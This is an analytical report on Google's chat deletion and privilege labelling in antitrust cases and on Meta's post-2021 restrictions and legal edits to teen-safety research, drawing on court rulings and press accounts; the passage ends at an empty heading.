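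Mehta had also tested Google's privilege claims on a random sample of 210 emails from the roughly 21,000 then in dispute. Google reread the sample and withdrew its claims on 26 emails, or 12%. Mehta considered about three-quarters of the other 184 clearly privileged. The rest needed more context, but he saw no sign of bad faith in them. If 12% of the 16,000 emails still withheld in May were also wrongly labelled, Google was withholding about 1,920 that it should have produced, which Mehta thought was too many to ignore.

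So a false label seldom kept an email out of the case for good, but the delay still mattered. Google had redacted an email of Yuki Richardson, an employee, and it produced the full text in January 2022, almost four weeks after government lawyers had questioned her under oath. The Justice Department could also afford to challenge tens of thousands of privilege claims over nine months, but a homeowner suing Larkfield over a burned garage could not. The same labels might therefore hide more in an ordinary injury case than in this one.

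### Chats that lasted a day

Deletion is a more serious problem than labelling, because no later review can recover deleted messages. *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law re Chat Preservation* (Donato, 2023) describes how long Google kept each type of message. Employees could switch a chat's "history" on or off, and it was off by default for most chats.

| Type of message | Normal lifetime | Under a litigation hold |
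|---|---|---|
| Email | 18 months | Google kept it automatically, and the employee could not override this |
| Chat with history off | 24 hours | Google still deleted it unless the employee acted |
| One-to-one chat with history on | 30 days | Google kept it |
| Group chat with history on | 18 months | Google kept it |
| Threaded room, where history was always on | 18 months | Google kept it |

In Donato's view, Google was "perfectly free" to run a chat service with any retention period it liked before a lawsuit. But once Epic sued in August 2020, Google unquestionably had a duty to preserve evidence. It put about 360 people under a litigation hold and told them not to chat about the case. They were told to switch history on if a conversation strayed onto it, but nobody at Google checked whether they did. Switching history on saved only the messages that followed.

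Jamie Rosenberg, a former vice president who had become a part-time adviser, kept chat history off throughout his time at Google and did nothing to preserve chats for the case. He could not say in detail which topics were relevant to it. Tian Lim, who worked on the app store, sometimes pasted messages into a document but more often told colleagues the substance of them, and believed this was enough. He said he was under so many legal holds that "it's impossible to think that way" about each message. His explanation is believable, and it suggests that a company sued as often as Google cannot rely on employees to sort evidence by hand.

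Google's head of information governance, Genaro Lopez, said that the short retention period protected privacy, saved storage, reduced security risks and made employees more productive. Lopez knew of no study of the cost of keeping the chats, even for this one case. He described chat as a place for coffee invitations and birth announcements, but Donato found abundant evidence that employees used it to discuss business, including the contracts in dispute.

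Some employees' messages show why they liked having chat history off. In February 2023 Google produced about 52,000 further chats on Donato's orders. "Since history is turned on, be mindful of putting anything discoverable here," one employee had written. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* quotes another who refused to turn history on because the discussion was getting into "legal and potentially competitive territory." These employees name discovery as their reason. They could not have been worried only about leaks, since a colleague can photograph a chat within 24 hours as easily as a year later. But plaintiffs' lawyers picked these quotations from chats that survived, so they don't show how often employees thought this way.

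Google was also slow to disclose that it was deleting chats. According to the Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023), a questionnaire asked Google what it was doing to preserve documents, and Google replied in November 2019 that its legal hold "suspends auto-deletion." Only on 11 January 2023 did Google acknowledge to the department that it was still deleting chats, and the deletions continued until February. In San Francisco, Google had assured Donato in October 2020 that it was taking appropriate steps to preserve evidence. It later claimed that it could not change the history setting for individual employees, which Donato found to be untrue.

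The Justice Department argued that Google's duty to preserve evidence began more than a year before Epic sued. By May 2019 Google was claiming work-product protection, which covers material prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit, for documents about the government's investigation. The department argued that Google must therefore have expected a lawsuit when it deleted the chats. By the same argument, any company that sends a risk study through its lawyers and claims work-product protection for the result would also have to keep the related messages.

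Donato concluded in March 2023 that Google had deleted chats with intent to deprive its opponents of them, a finding that Rule 37(e) requires for its harshest measures. He reached this conclusion because Google preserved email automatically but not chats, did not check on employees, and gave no explanation for staying silent. He ordered Google to pay the legal fees the plaintiffs had spent on the issue. He refused to use the deleted chats as grounds for deciding the case against Google, and postponed any further penalty until he had seen the rest of the evidence.

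### Words to avoid

Google also taught employees which words to avoid. In August 2020 The Markup, a news site, published guidance from Google's parent company, Alphabet, that discouraged staff from writing "market," "barriers to entry" or "network effects." Antitrust lawyers use these terms to argue that a company is a monopoly. The Justice Department quotes a Google employee who wrote to colleagues, "Let's not talk about markets and market share via email." In a separate thread, a vice president copied in a lawyer because the message would contain "trigger words," which the Justice Department took to mean terms such as "leverage."

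In the Epic trial, such words became evidence about how to define the market. Google argued that its app store competed with Apple's, which would have made its market share look smaller. Epic argued for a market made up only of Android apps, and showed jurors internal documents in which Google employees called other Android app stores "store rivals." In *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Donato cited those documents when he upheld the verdict.

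Google could have had an innocent reason for the list. "Market" has a technical meaning in antitrust law, and an engineer who uses it loosely may appear to admit something that isn't true. Google cited articles and a treatise from the American Bar Association that give similar advice about legal conclusions and labelling. But a rule against the word also stops people who would have used it correctly. GM's list had the same fault and was more dangerous, because it discouraged the words "safety" and "defect."

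In his August 2024 opinion, Mehta noted that the search case lacked the openly aggressive messages that had hurt Microsoft in its antitrust trial in the 1990s. He concluded that Google had learned from such cases and trained its employees, "rather effectively," not to create bad evidence. Edelman quotes his surprise at "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail." This comes close to a judicial finding that earlier lawsuits changed what a company wrote down. It is still an inference, because nobody can know what Google's employees would have written without those lawsuits. Google may also have left fewer aggressive messages because it had fewer aggressive intentions, though Mehta had just found that Google broke the law and so had reason to prefer his own explanation.

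### What the missing evidence cost Google

The Epic trial began in November 2023, and the deleted chats soon became an issue. Donato ordered Walker to appear in person and lost patience with his answers, telling him, "You're tap dancing around here" (Bloomberg Law, *Google Legal Chief Faces Rebuke by Judge Over Missing Chats*, 2023). By the close of evidence, Donato was calling the deletions and "bogus" privilege claims a "frontal assault on the administration of justice" (Albarazi, *Judge Slams Google's 'Deeply Troubling' Tactics As Trial Ends*, 2023).

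Donato told jurors in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) that they "may infer" that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. This was a milder penalty than Rule 37(e) allowed, since he could have told them that they must. The jury found unanimously for Epic. It is impossible to tell whether the instruction made any difference, because the jurors had also heard 45 witnesses, had more than 300 documents to consider, and did not have to say which evidence had persuaded them.

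Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases without juries. In August 2024 Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He declined to impose sanctions over the chats because sanctions would not have changed that result, but said this did not exonerate Google. Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) quotes his warning that a company takes a serious risk when it leaves its employees to work out which evidence to keep. He added that Google "may not be so lucky in the next one."

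At a hearing later that month, Judge Brinkema said that Google had probably destroyed a lot of evidence, but she imposed no penalty before the trial. In April 2025 she ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising-technology markets. In a passage that Edelman quotes, she wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on preserving evidence "may well be sanctionable," but she imposed no sanction because the surviving documents and the testimony had already proved the case.

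Under the logic of these two rulings, a judge who already has enough evidence to find a company liable does not need to presume anything about the missing messages, so the company faces no extra penalty for deleting them. The presumption matters most when the missing messages would have decided the case, but in those cases the plaintiff has the least evidence and the greatest need to persuade the judge that the deletion was deliberate. A cynical general counsel could conclude from all three outcomes that deletion leads to some legal fees, uncomfortable testimony and a jury instruction of uncertain effect, though a more cautious one would notice that Donato had considered deciding the entire case on this ground.

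### What Google changed afterwards

In February 2023, before Donato had ruled and shortly before the Justice Department filed its own motion, Google switched history on for all 383 employees under the hold in the Epic case and removed their ability to switch it off. It later made history the default for everyone, so employees now leave a record unless they make an effort to avoid it. The Verge's *Judge James Donato rejects Google's assertion that chats should have been treated* (2023) describes an exchange in which a lawyer for Epic suggested that Google had done this because it "got caught." Walker said Google acted "after we found that employees hadn't been following the directions we'd given." On either account, the litigation produced the change.

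The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that one group of employees responded to the new settings by starting a WhatsApp conversation, where Google could not keep the messages. One group is weak evidence about a company of Google's size, but it illustrates a limit of any retention policy, since people who want to avoid a record can switch to another app, phone each other or talk in person.

### Apple and Amazon

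Judges treated two other companies more harshly in 2025 over their privilege claims. Epic had also sued Apple and won an order requiring it to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers examined whether Apple had obeyed, Apple withheld a large share of its internal documents as privileged, then dropped many of its privilege claims after she made it review the documents again. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt for violating the order. She also found that Apple had abused privilege to delay the proceedings, and made it pay Epic's legal costs on that issue.

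The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued Amazon for signing people up to its Prime subscription without proper consent. Amazon withheld tens of thousands of documents as privileged, then gave up most of its privilege claims when the FTC challenged them. Judge John Chun called its conduct tantamount to bad faith.

These rulings are consistent with Mehta's. He was considering how employees had written emails years before the lawsuit, and he found no bad faith in the sample he checked. Gonzalez Rogers and Chun were considering claims that Apple's and Amazon's lawyers had made in cases already before them, where a judge's power to punish is much clearer. Training employees to add a lawyer to every sensitive email therefore carries little risk for a company until its lawyers have to decide whether to defend the privilege labels in a lawsuit.

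### From competition to safety

The disputed contracts posed no physical danger, and the missing messages concerned competition. Even without those messages, Google had produced more than 4.5 million documents in the search case alone by March 2022, and the government used them to win.

Google's defence of the 2015 slide, that it belonged to the privacy section, makes the training more relevant to safety. If that is right, Google was teaching new employees who handled privacy problems to write to a lawyer under a privilege label. Privacy failures harm users, and a record of one is much more like a test result than a record of a negotiation with LG is. The Justice Department also quotes an internal email about subjects with legal ramifications, "such as privacy": "the way to discuss it is in person." Lawyers have real work to do on privacy, which is a reasonable explanation for the slide,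 but it is harder to find one for avoiding writing altogether.

In one exercise from the training, two employees have been working all night on Rockabye, a component of an imaginary product called the gStroller, and it has just crashed for the fourteenth time. One of them, Echo, has drafted an angry email headed "This Thing Will Never Work" to the team lead, who took the night off to watch basketball. Trainees are asked what Echo should do. The approved answers are to send the email in the morning or to talk to the team lead then. An off-the-record chat is marked in red, as a choice to avoid, with the explanation that it is "better than sending the email, but not without risk," because somebody might copy the message and keep it.

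The Justice Department quoted "better than sending" as proof that Google promoted disappearing chats. That is unfair to the trainers, who were discouraging the option and had told employees at the start that the course was not about "hiding stuff" or keeping quiet about things that needed fixing. The exercise is mostly about controlling one's temper. But an engineer who chooses the approved answer, a conversation in the morning, leaves no written record of fourteen failures unless somebody logs them elsewhere, and Donato's description of the exercise mentions no advice to do so.

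Companies might be expected to take more care with safety records than with the messages in these cases, because a memo like Larkfield's can save more than it costs by leading to an earlier repair. An email about market share offers Google no comparable saving, so the company loses little by discouraging it. Google could therefore rationally keep its fault reports while deleting its messages about Samsung. But from 2008 its chat system deleted messages after 24 hours by default, whether an engineer was describing a fault or an executive was discussing a rival.

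## Meta: limits on internal research after the 2021 leak

Google's deleted chats mostly concerned competition. The disputed records at Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, are studies of harm to users that first became public when an employee leaked them. Meta tightened control over its research within weeks. Its executives and critics both attribute the change to the leak, but some of the new rules would hinder a plaintiff's lawyer much more than a leaker.

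### What Frances Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dugan (2021) recounts in *What Facebook is hiding from us* that the *Journal* began publishing in September with a story about XCheck, a programme that let celebrities and politicians break Facebook's rules. The next story, on 14 September, drew on the company's research into teenage girls. In that research, 32% of the girls reported that Instagram added to their unhappiness at times when they disliked their bodies.

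By the end of October, dozens of other outlets had published stories based on the same documents, according to The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021). The Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* counts 19 internal studies of teenagers' mental and physical health among those documents.

Meta replied that the press had picked out the worst result. It said that on 11 of the 12 problems in the research, all except body image, more of the teenage girls who had the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. The reply has some merit. A girl's belief that Instagram made her feel worse does not prove that it did, and the Shorenstein Center cites several university studies that found little evidence of a link between social media and poor mental health. But the headline still hurt Meta, and a company that had never asked girls the question would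 not have faced such a headline.

### Zuckerberg's email

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made much the same point the next day, 15 September, in an email to senior executives, including Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, and Nick Clegg, the head of global affairs. He wrote that recent events had made him consider changing the company's "approach to research and analytics around social issues." The email became public in early 2026, after New Mexico's attorney general obtained it through discovery in a lawsuit accusing Meta of misleading the public about children's safety. The Verge described the email in an article that also appears on Digitpatrox as *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*.

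Zuckerberg mainly compared Meta with Apple, which "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff." He wrote that Apple treated what people did on its services as their own responsibility, so it had never built up a staff or a collection of studies examining the drawbacks, and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them." He thought YouTube seemed to "intentionally bury its head in the sand," while Twitter and Snap perhaps lacked the resources to do such research. He also thought Meta attracted more criticism because it reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies, which made its platforms appear to have more of it.

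9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* objects that comparing Meta with Apple makes no sense, because Apple does not run a social network and Meta runs the two largest. That is a good reason for Meta to do more research than Apple, but it does not show that Zuckerberg was wrong about the incentive to do less, since a company that looks for harm will end up holding documents that describe it.

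The email did not order anyone to stop the research. Zuckerberg thought Meta deserved praise for its research and complained that leaks made the work harder. In *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, Hughes and Swift (2026) describe his question more starkly, as whether Meta should stop researching harm to users' mental health.

At least two executives wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, wrote that leaks "suck, and will continue to happen," but that trying to understand these problems was "the responsible thing to do." He suggested limiting the work to problems that showed a clear correlation with use of Meta's products. Identifying those problems would itself require research. David Ginsberg, another vice president, largely agreed with Olivan.

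A few days later Guy Rosen, who led Meta's "integrity" work against abuse and harmful content, set out options. The mildest included centralising the teams that studied highly sensitive topics, so that Meta could better control who saw their material. The most extreme was to disband the teams and hire outsiders when the company needed a study. The executives recommended centralising. They planned to announce it just after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress in December, until Mosseri warned that the news would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something." Meta announced the change before he testified.

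The reasons these executives gave all concern leaks and press coverage, and none of the published passages mentions a lawsuit. The only hint of one is the phrase "privileged and confidential" at the end of Zuckerberg's subject line, which is much like the label Google taught its employees to add. New Mexico obtained the email despite this phrase.

### New rules for sensitive research

Meta changed its research rules about six weeks after the leak, according to the TechCrunch report *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*. In an internal Q&A, Meta told staff that it now had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations." *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025), a former Meta researcher's written answers to senators, contains this wording.

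Ten US senators, citing two internal documents, describe a "Social Issues Protocol" in a letter to Zuckerberg (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025). The protocol required additional advance review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and human trafficking. Researchers who worked on safety or young people also had to show their plans, data and reports to an assigned company lawyer. The lawyer assigned to Savage reviewed everything meant for anyone but Savage's manager.

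Meta and Savage disagree about how much power these lawyers had. Meta says they only gave advice and that research leaders decided which studies to pursue. Savage says the lawyers approved and rejected studies, decided their scope, and edited findings. The allegation that they edited findings is also part of a separate court dispute over privilege.

According to TechCrunch, Meta suggested two ways for researchers to limit the risk of sensitive work. They could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their messages from "adverse parties," and they could write more vaguely, avoiding terms such as "illegal" or "not compliant." Part of this is ordinary legal advice, since a psychologist is seldom qualified to say what is illegal. But a researcher who finds that a product breaks a safety rule needs some way to say so, just as GM's engineers needed the word "defect." Meta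 says there is nothing controversial about lawyers explaining privilege, and that it changed the rules to make research accurate and get the findings into product decisions.

Other measures were plainly meant to prevent leaks. That autumn, ten of the 70 talks Meta had already approved for an internal research summit went through a second, stricter review to reduce the risk of a leak, according to *Meta facebook leak lockdown* (2021), a report from The Verge. Clegg and other leaders also slowed the release of integrity research inside the company. Whistleblowers Blog reports that Meta restricted internal discussions of research on mental health and radicalisation to the employees directly involved.

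### Studies of children in virtual reality

The most serious allegations come from Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual-reality headsets. In September 2025, six current and former researchers submitted a disclosure to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the FTC, according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them. They supplied sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Two of them, Savage and Jason Sattizahn, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September.

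Savage led research on young people's safety in virtual reality and was for a time the only person doing it. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, says that Meta did not allow anyone to investigate what kinds of harm children were suffering there. Meanwhile, Meta was preparing to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, under the name Project Salsa. Savage asked to do research with children aged 10 to 12. The assigned lawyer took several months to find a way to do this, and Savage never received permission. Meta says it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that it consulted children and their parents when it designed accounts for this age group.

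Savage turned to the public reviews in Meta's app store. They described bullying, grooming and adults making sexual approaches to children. Reviews can show that these things happen but not how often, and Savage told the senators that Meta had prevented the research that would have produced a percentage.

Savage also proposed Project Horton, a study of better ways to estimate users' ages, for example from their height or the distance between their pupils. Meta approved the study and then cancelled it. The company says its research leaders dropped it because Meta was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replies that Meta had released the controls before it approved Horton, and that a child can type in a false birth date. Dated documents would show whether the release or the approval came first.

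Some studies went ahead without certain questions. The senators, citing the sworn declarations, write that researchers received guidance not to ask teenagers anything that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. The *Journal*'s 2021 story was about body image.

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes one of his first studies at Reality Labs, in which 44% of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. The definition of harm was broad enough to include rudeness, which 39% reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Harm in virtual reality caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. After these results, Sattizahn says, Meta removed all the questions about emotional and psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he recalls raising his objections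 with a company lawyer, who replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." His account of the conversation rests on memory. If he is right about the questions, Meta could also no longer tell whether its later safety features reduced the distress.

The allegation of deleted data concerns an interview that Sattizahn's team held in Germany with a mother and her teenage son. The son said that strangers in virtual reality regularly made sexual advances to his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn says his boss made him delete the recording, and that Meta demanded he erase any evidence of such dangers. Meta neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that any such deletion would have been meant to comply with American and European privacy law, which requires companies to delete information collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

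Both researchers answer that the laws did not apply, because nobody interviewed the younger boy or recorded identifying details about him, and that his mother had consented anyway. They are probably right about the American law, which governs information that online services collect from children. The European rules are broader and cover information about any identifiable person, whoever supplies it. A recording of the boy's mother and brother might well identify him. That could justify deleting the recording, but it is a poor reason to leave an anonymous account of the danger out of a report.

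### How "actual knowledge" discourages research

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a website or app aimed at children to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. A service for a general audience has this duty only if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from such a child. Once it knows, it must get consent or delete the information, and Meta removes the account.

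Meta's incentive differs from Ford's, because Ford had to build a reasonably safe car whether or not it ran crash tests. Under COPPA, a general-audience service can acquire a duty by learning a user's age, and it may then lose the user as well. Savage argues that Meta avoided good data on users' ages because removing underage users would have reduced the activity figures it reports to shareholders.

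It is less clear what kind of research would give the company actual knowledge. It probably has that knowledge once a researcher learns that a particular account belongs to a nine-year-old. A survey estimating that many unnamed users are under 13 may not be enough, though a cautious lawyer could prefer not to take the risk.

The senators write that Meta's legal staff reportedly gave "regulatory concerns" and risk to the company's reputation as reasons for refusing studies. They say these concerns included an effort to avoid actual knowledge of children on the platform, though that wording is theirs, not a lawyer's. They base the passage on one internal document and one sworn declaration. In a separate affidavit, a researcher says he thought a lawyer was telling him to avoid data that could "implicate the company in future engagements with regulators." Meta says he misunderstood and that the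 lawyer was trying to keep him to the approved purpose of his study, which did not involve information about users under 13.

Sattizahn also says that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them. A document confirming this would be strong evidence of wilful blindness.

Meta did have some information about its users' ages. According to one exhibit that the senators quote, 57.5% of teenagers lied about their age on Meta's Quest headsets. Senator Blackburn, in a question to the two witnesses, cited internal documents suggesting that in some virtual rooms as many as 80 to 90% of users were under ten. These figures weaken the claim that Meta managed to avoid knowing about underage users. They also make it harder to see what legal benefit Meta gained by refusing further studies, unless its lawyers were relying on the difference between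 knowing that many users are children and knowing that a particular user is a child.

Only the FTC and state officials can enforce COPPA, so any fear Meta has of gaining actual knowledge is mainly a fear of regulators. Project Salsa fits this explanation. Sattizahn says an internal presentation described the lower age limit as an "alternative" way to respond to the FTC's pressure over underage accounts, since Meta would no longer have to find and remove the accounts of ten-year-olds allowed under the rules. The same presentation mentioned growth. Meta says it chose the age of ten to offer suitable content.

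### Meta's count of approved studies

Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said the allegations relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative." She added that since early 2022 Meta had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The number is good evidence against a general ban, but the researchers say they never alleged one. Sattizahn points out that the six of them did many of those studies themselves. The count also includes approvals that led nowhere, as Horton's did, and it does not show how many of the studies concerned children or which questions Meta removed. The senators asked Meta for a list of the proposals it rejected or changed, with reasons, which would be more informative.

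Meta has also allowed some research under a commitment that neither it nor its researchers could restrict the findings. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) presents studies of the 2020 election that its staff designed with 17 outside academics. But Meta made that commitment before Haugen's leak, and the studies dealt with politics rather than harm to children, so they are weak evidence about the later rules.

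### Was it the leak?

The leak clearly set off the changes. Zuckerberg raised the question one day after the Instagram story, and managers later told Savage that the rules would "protect" researchers if their work leaked. But some of the measures suggest other motives.

| What Meta did | Evidence | Reason on record | Mainly useful against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed some research talks twice | Press report from 2021 | Reducing the risk of leaks | Leaks |
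| Restricted access to research discussions | Employees' accounts in the press | Detecting further leaks | Leaks |
| Suggested involving lawyers | Press account of the policy change | Protecting messages from "adverse parties" | Lawsuits and regulators |
| Suggested vaguer wording | The same press account | Limiting the risk of sensitive research | All of these |
| Refused studies of harm to children | Sworn declarations and a document; Meta disputes them | "Regulatory concerns" and reputation | Regulators and bad press |

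The suggestion to involve lawyers is the best evidence that Meta was thinking about discovery, since a newspaper is not an "adverse party" in the legal sense. But the phrase covers both regulators and private plaintiffs, so it does not show which worried Meta more.

Lawsuits over harm to teenagers followed soon after the leak. Ohio's attorney general sued in November 2021 on behalf of investors who had lost money when the share price fell. Families began suing over teenagers' mental health early in 2022. New Mexico sued in December 2023, relying partly on employees' messages from 2020 and 2021, as Fortune (2024) reported. Any competent lawyer reading the *Journal* in September 2021 would have expected such lawsuits, so the leak could have changed what Meta recorded by making them more likely.

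Savage says the legal scrutiny became more severe over time, and doubts that Meta would have allowed reports from the first half of 2022 to appear in 2023. This growing strictness fits better with the growing number of lawsuits and the FTC's pressure than with concern about leaks alone, which might have made the rules strictest just after Haugen's leak and looser later. Meta could also have taken time to put its new system into practice. In Whistleblower Aid's announcement, Sattizahn says that Meta lowered the age limit because it was "scared of the lawsuits" over underage users. That is his interpretation, and he does not attribute it to anyone who made the decision.

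Meta had also stopped at least one awkward line of research before Haugen went to the press. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who gave it up for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted by American Bazaar. American school districts suing Meta obtained the documents through discovery and allege that Meta shut the research down because of this result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. That objection is reasonable, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and those who had read that it was bad for them may have expected to feel better, but Meta could have tried a better design if it wanted the answer.

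Mercury ended before the 2021 leak, so the leak cannot have been the reason for ending it. Meta had a commercial reason to dislike evidence that people felt better without its product, and would have had it even if American courts had no discovery. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) describes newer court documents that show Meta planning to influence findings about social media through the choice of study designs. O'Connor, a philosopher of science, sees this as an attempt to control the public story about Meta's platforms. That would be a publicity motive, which leads a company to commission more research of the kind it likes rather than less research overall.

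In the summer of 2026, Tennessee's attorney general told a jury that Meta's employees had learned through its systematic research programme that teenagers were in danger, yet the public "warning never came," according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. In August, the jury also heard a former researcher accuse the company of unethically suppressing and interfering with internal studies, according to Yuan (2026), *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*.

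A senior Meta data analyst told the same jury that the company should not release its user research publicly. He had seen during a famous leak how such work could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented," according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He was defending secrecy about research, and a company can keep its research secret while still doing a great deal of it and writing it all down. But Tennessee was using Meta's internal research against the company in the trial where he testified.

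## Meta: lawyers' edits to teen safety research and the fight over privilege

After the 2021 leak, Meta researchers who studied young people had to show their work to an assigned company lawyer. Meta says these lawyers only gave advice. Some of that advice survives in four internal documents, dated between 12 November 2022 and 7 July 2023, in which employees told each other what the lawyers wanted.

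Meta handed the documents over in a lawsuit that the District of Columbia filed in October 2023 under its consumer-protection law. Starting in March 2025, the District's lawyers told Meta that some passages looked like legal advice, and Meta demanded the documents back. The District asked the D.C. Superior Court, a local trial court, to rule that Meta could not have them back.

Judge Yvonne Williams of that court read the documents privately and described them in October 2025. A federal court in Northern California, handling a much larger group of lawsuits, also read them privately and described them very differently in January 2026. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through the federal ruling document by document.

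| Document | According to Williams | According to the federal court |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing parts of the research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them | Employees discussed a "possible" change to the proposal for a study called MYST, and the wording ultimately stayed the same |
| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits | The two disputed messages did not mention changing evidence; at most, lawyers had discussed redesigning MYST |
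| 4 | Lawyers gave advice on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested several changes to the slides, and the slides changed |

### How Williams removed the privilege

The District first argued that Meta's privilege log did not describe the documents well enough, and the D.C. Superior Court agreed. But both sides accepted that the documents contained some privileged messages, so Judge Williams assumed for the sake of argument that Meta's claim of privilege was sound.

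The District then argued that Meta had waived the privilege, meaning that it had given up the protection by its own conduct. In an October 2021 interview, Meta's head of global affairs had denied that the company commissions research and then brushes it "under the carpet." Researchers had also answered general questions under oath about lawyers' part in their work, and the District said the answers contradicted the researchers' own messages. Williams rejected the argument because neither the interview nor the testimony had revealed any specific legal advice. Meta could therefore publicly deny burying research and still claim privilege for messages that might contradict the denial.

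That left the crime-fraud exception, which in the District also covers some serious misconduct that is neither a crime nor a fraud. Williams relied heavily on timing. Federal courts had combined many lawsuits over teenagers' mental health into one proceeding in California by 6 October 2022, five weeks before the date of the earliest document, so the subject of the research was already in litigation when Meta's lawyers told researchers to "remove," "block," "button up," "limit" or "update" their work. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed this advice to "obfuscate its potential liability," and she counted that as misconduct.

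Probable cause means reasonable grounds for a belief, which is much less than proof. Williams wrote in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done what she described.

Her point about timing is good, because Meta already had a duty to preserve evidence. The list of verbs is weaker, since a lawyer who asks someone to "update" a slide may be correcting it. Williams did not find that anyone had destroyed a document. Meta called the messages routine discussions with lawyers and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

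Meta asked her to reconsider and offered sworn statements from employees. On 5 January 2026 she refused, without considering the statements. She wrote that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). She added a broader reason, that the messages were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud." She also refused to let Meta appeal early, according to *Judge Blocks Meta's Bid to Hide Key Documents* by Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents families suing the company.

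### The surviving drafts

On 12 January the federal court refused to apply the exception to the same four documents. It said that privilege does not protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence or change it irreversibly, but it found no destruction because the earlier versions still existed and could be compared with the later ones to see what had changed. Meta had already produced seven versions of the MYST study and confirmed that it had kept the drafts from before the lawyers' advice. It had also kept the original slides from Document 4.

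The federal court also considered sworn statements of the kind that Williams had refused to look at. According to these, Meta's lawyers had never advised the employees to "delete, conceal, alter, or amend research data, results, or conclusions." This does not rule out a lawyer taking an alarming figure out of a presentation while leaving the data, results and conclusions untouched in the researchers' own files.

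Part of the disagreement comes from local law. Federal courts in California can require a party to show that the exception more likely than not applies, a higher standard than probable cause. The federal ruling was also conditional. Yuan (2026) reported in *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* that Meta could keep the messages confidential if it produced the complete drafts. If the drafts turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could try again.

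State attorneys general tried again to invoke the exception, this time over a slide deck that Meta's in-house lawyers had wanted to change. In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ordered Meta to produce the original deck but again refused to apply the exception, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees similar lawsuits in the Los Angeles state court, had sided with Meta on 15 January. She found nothing to show that Meta had destroyed or concealed evidence, but she let the plaintiffs criticise the research, its direction and Meta's failure to publish it.

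These rulings give companies a good reason to keep old drafts, because keeping them allowed Meta to protect its lawyers' advice. The rulings do much less about studies that lawyers weaken in advance. If a lawyer removes a survey question before anyone has answered it, the company never collects the answers, even if it keeps the draft containing the question.

The plaintiffs also needed a little luck to get some of the older drafts. Meta handed them over only under a federal court order that arose from a dispute over messages Meta had released by accident.

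Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court before a case is over. The court refused on 16 July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), it would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. The refusal left Williams's orders in force without endorsing her reasoning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had opposed her ruling, also says the court found that any error was not clear and indisputable.

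### Would the ruling discourage people from asking lawyers?

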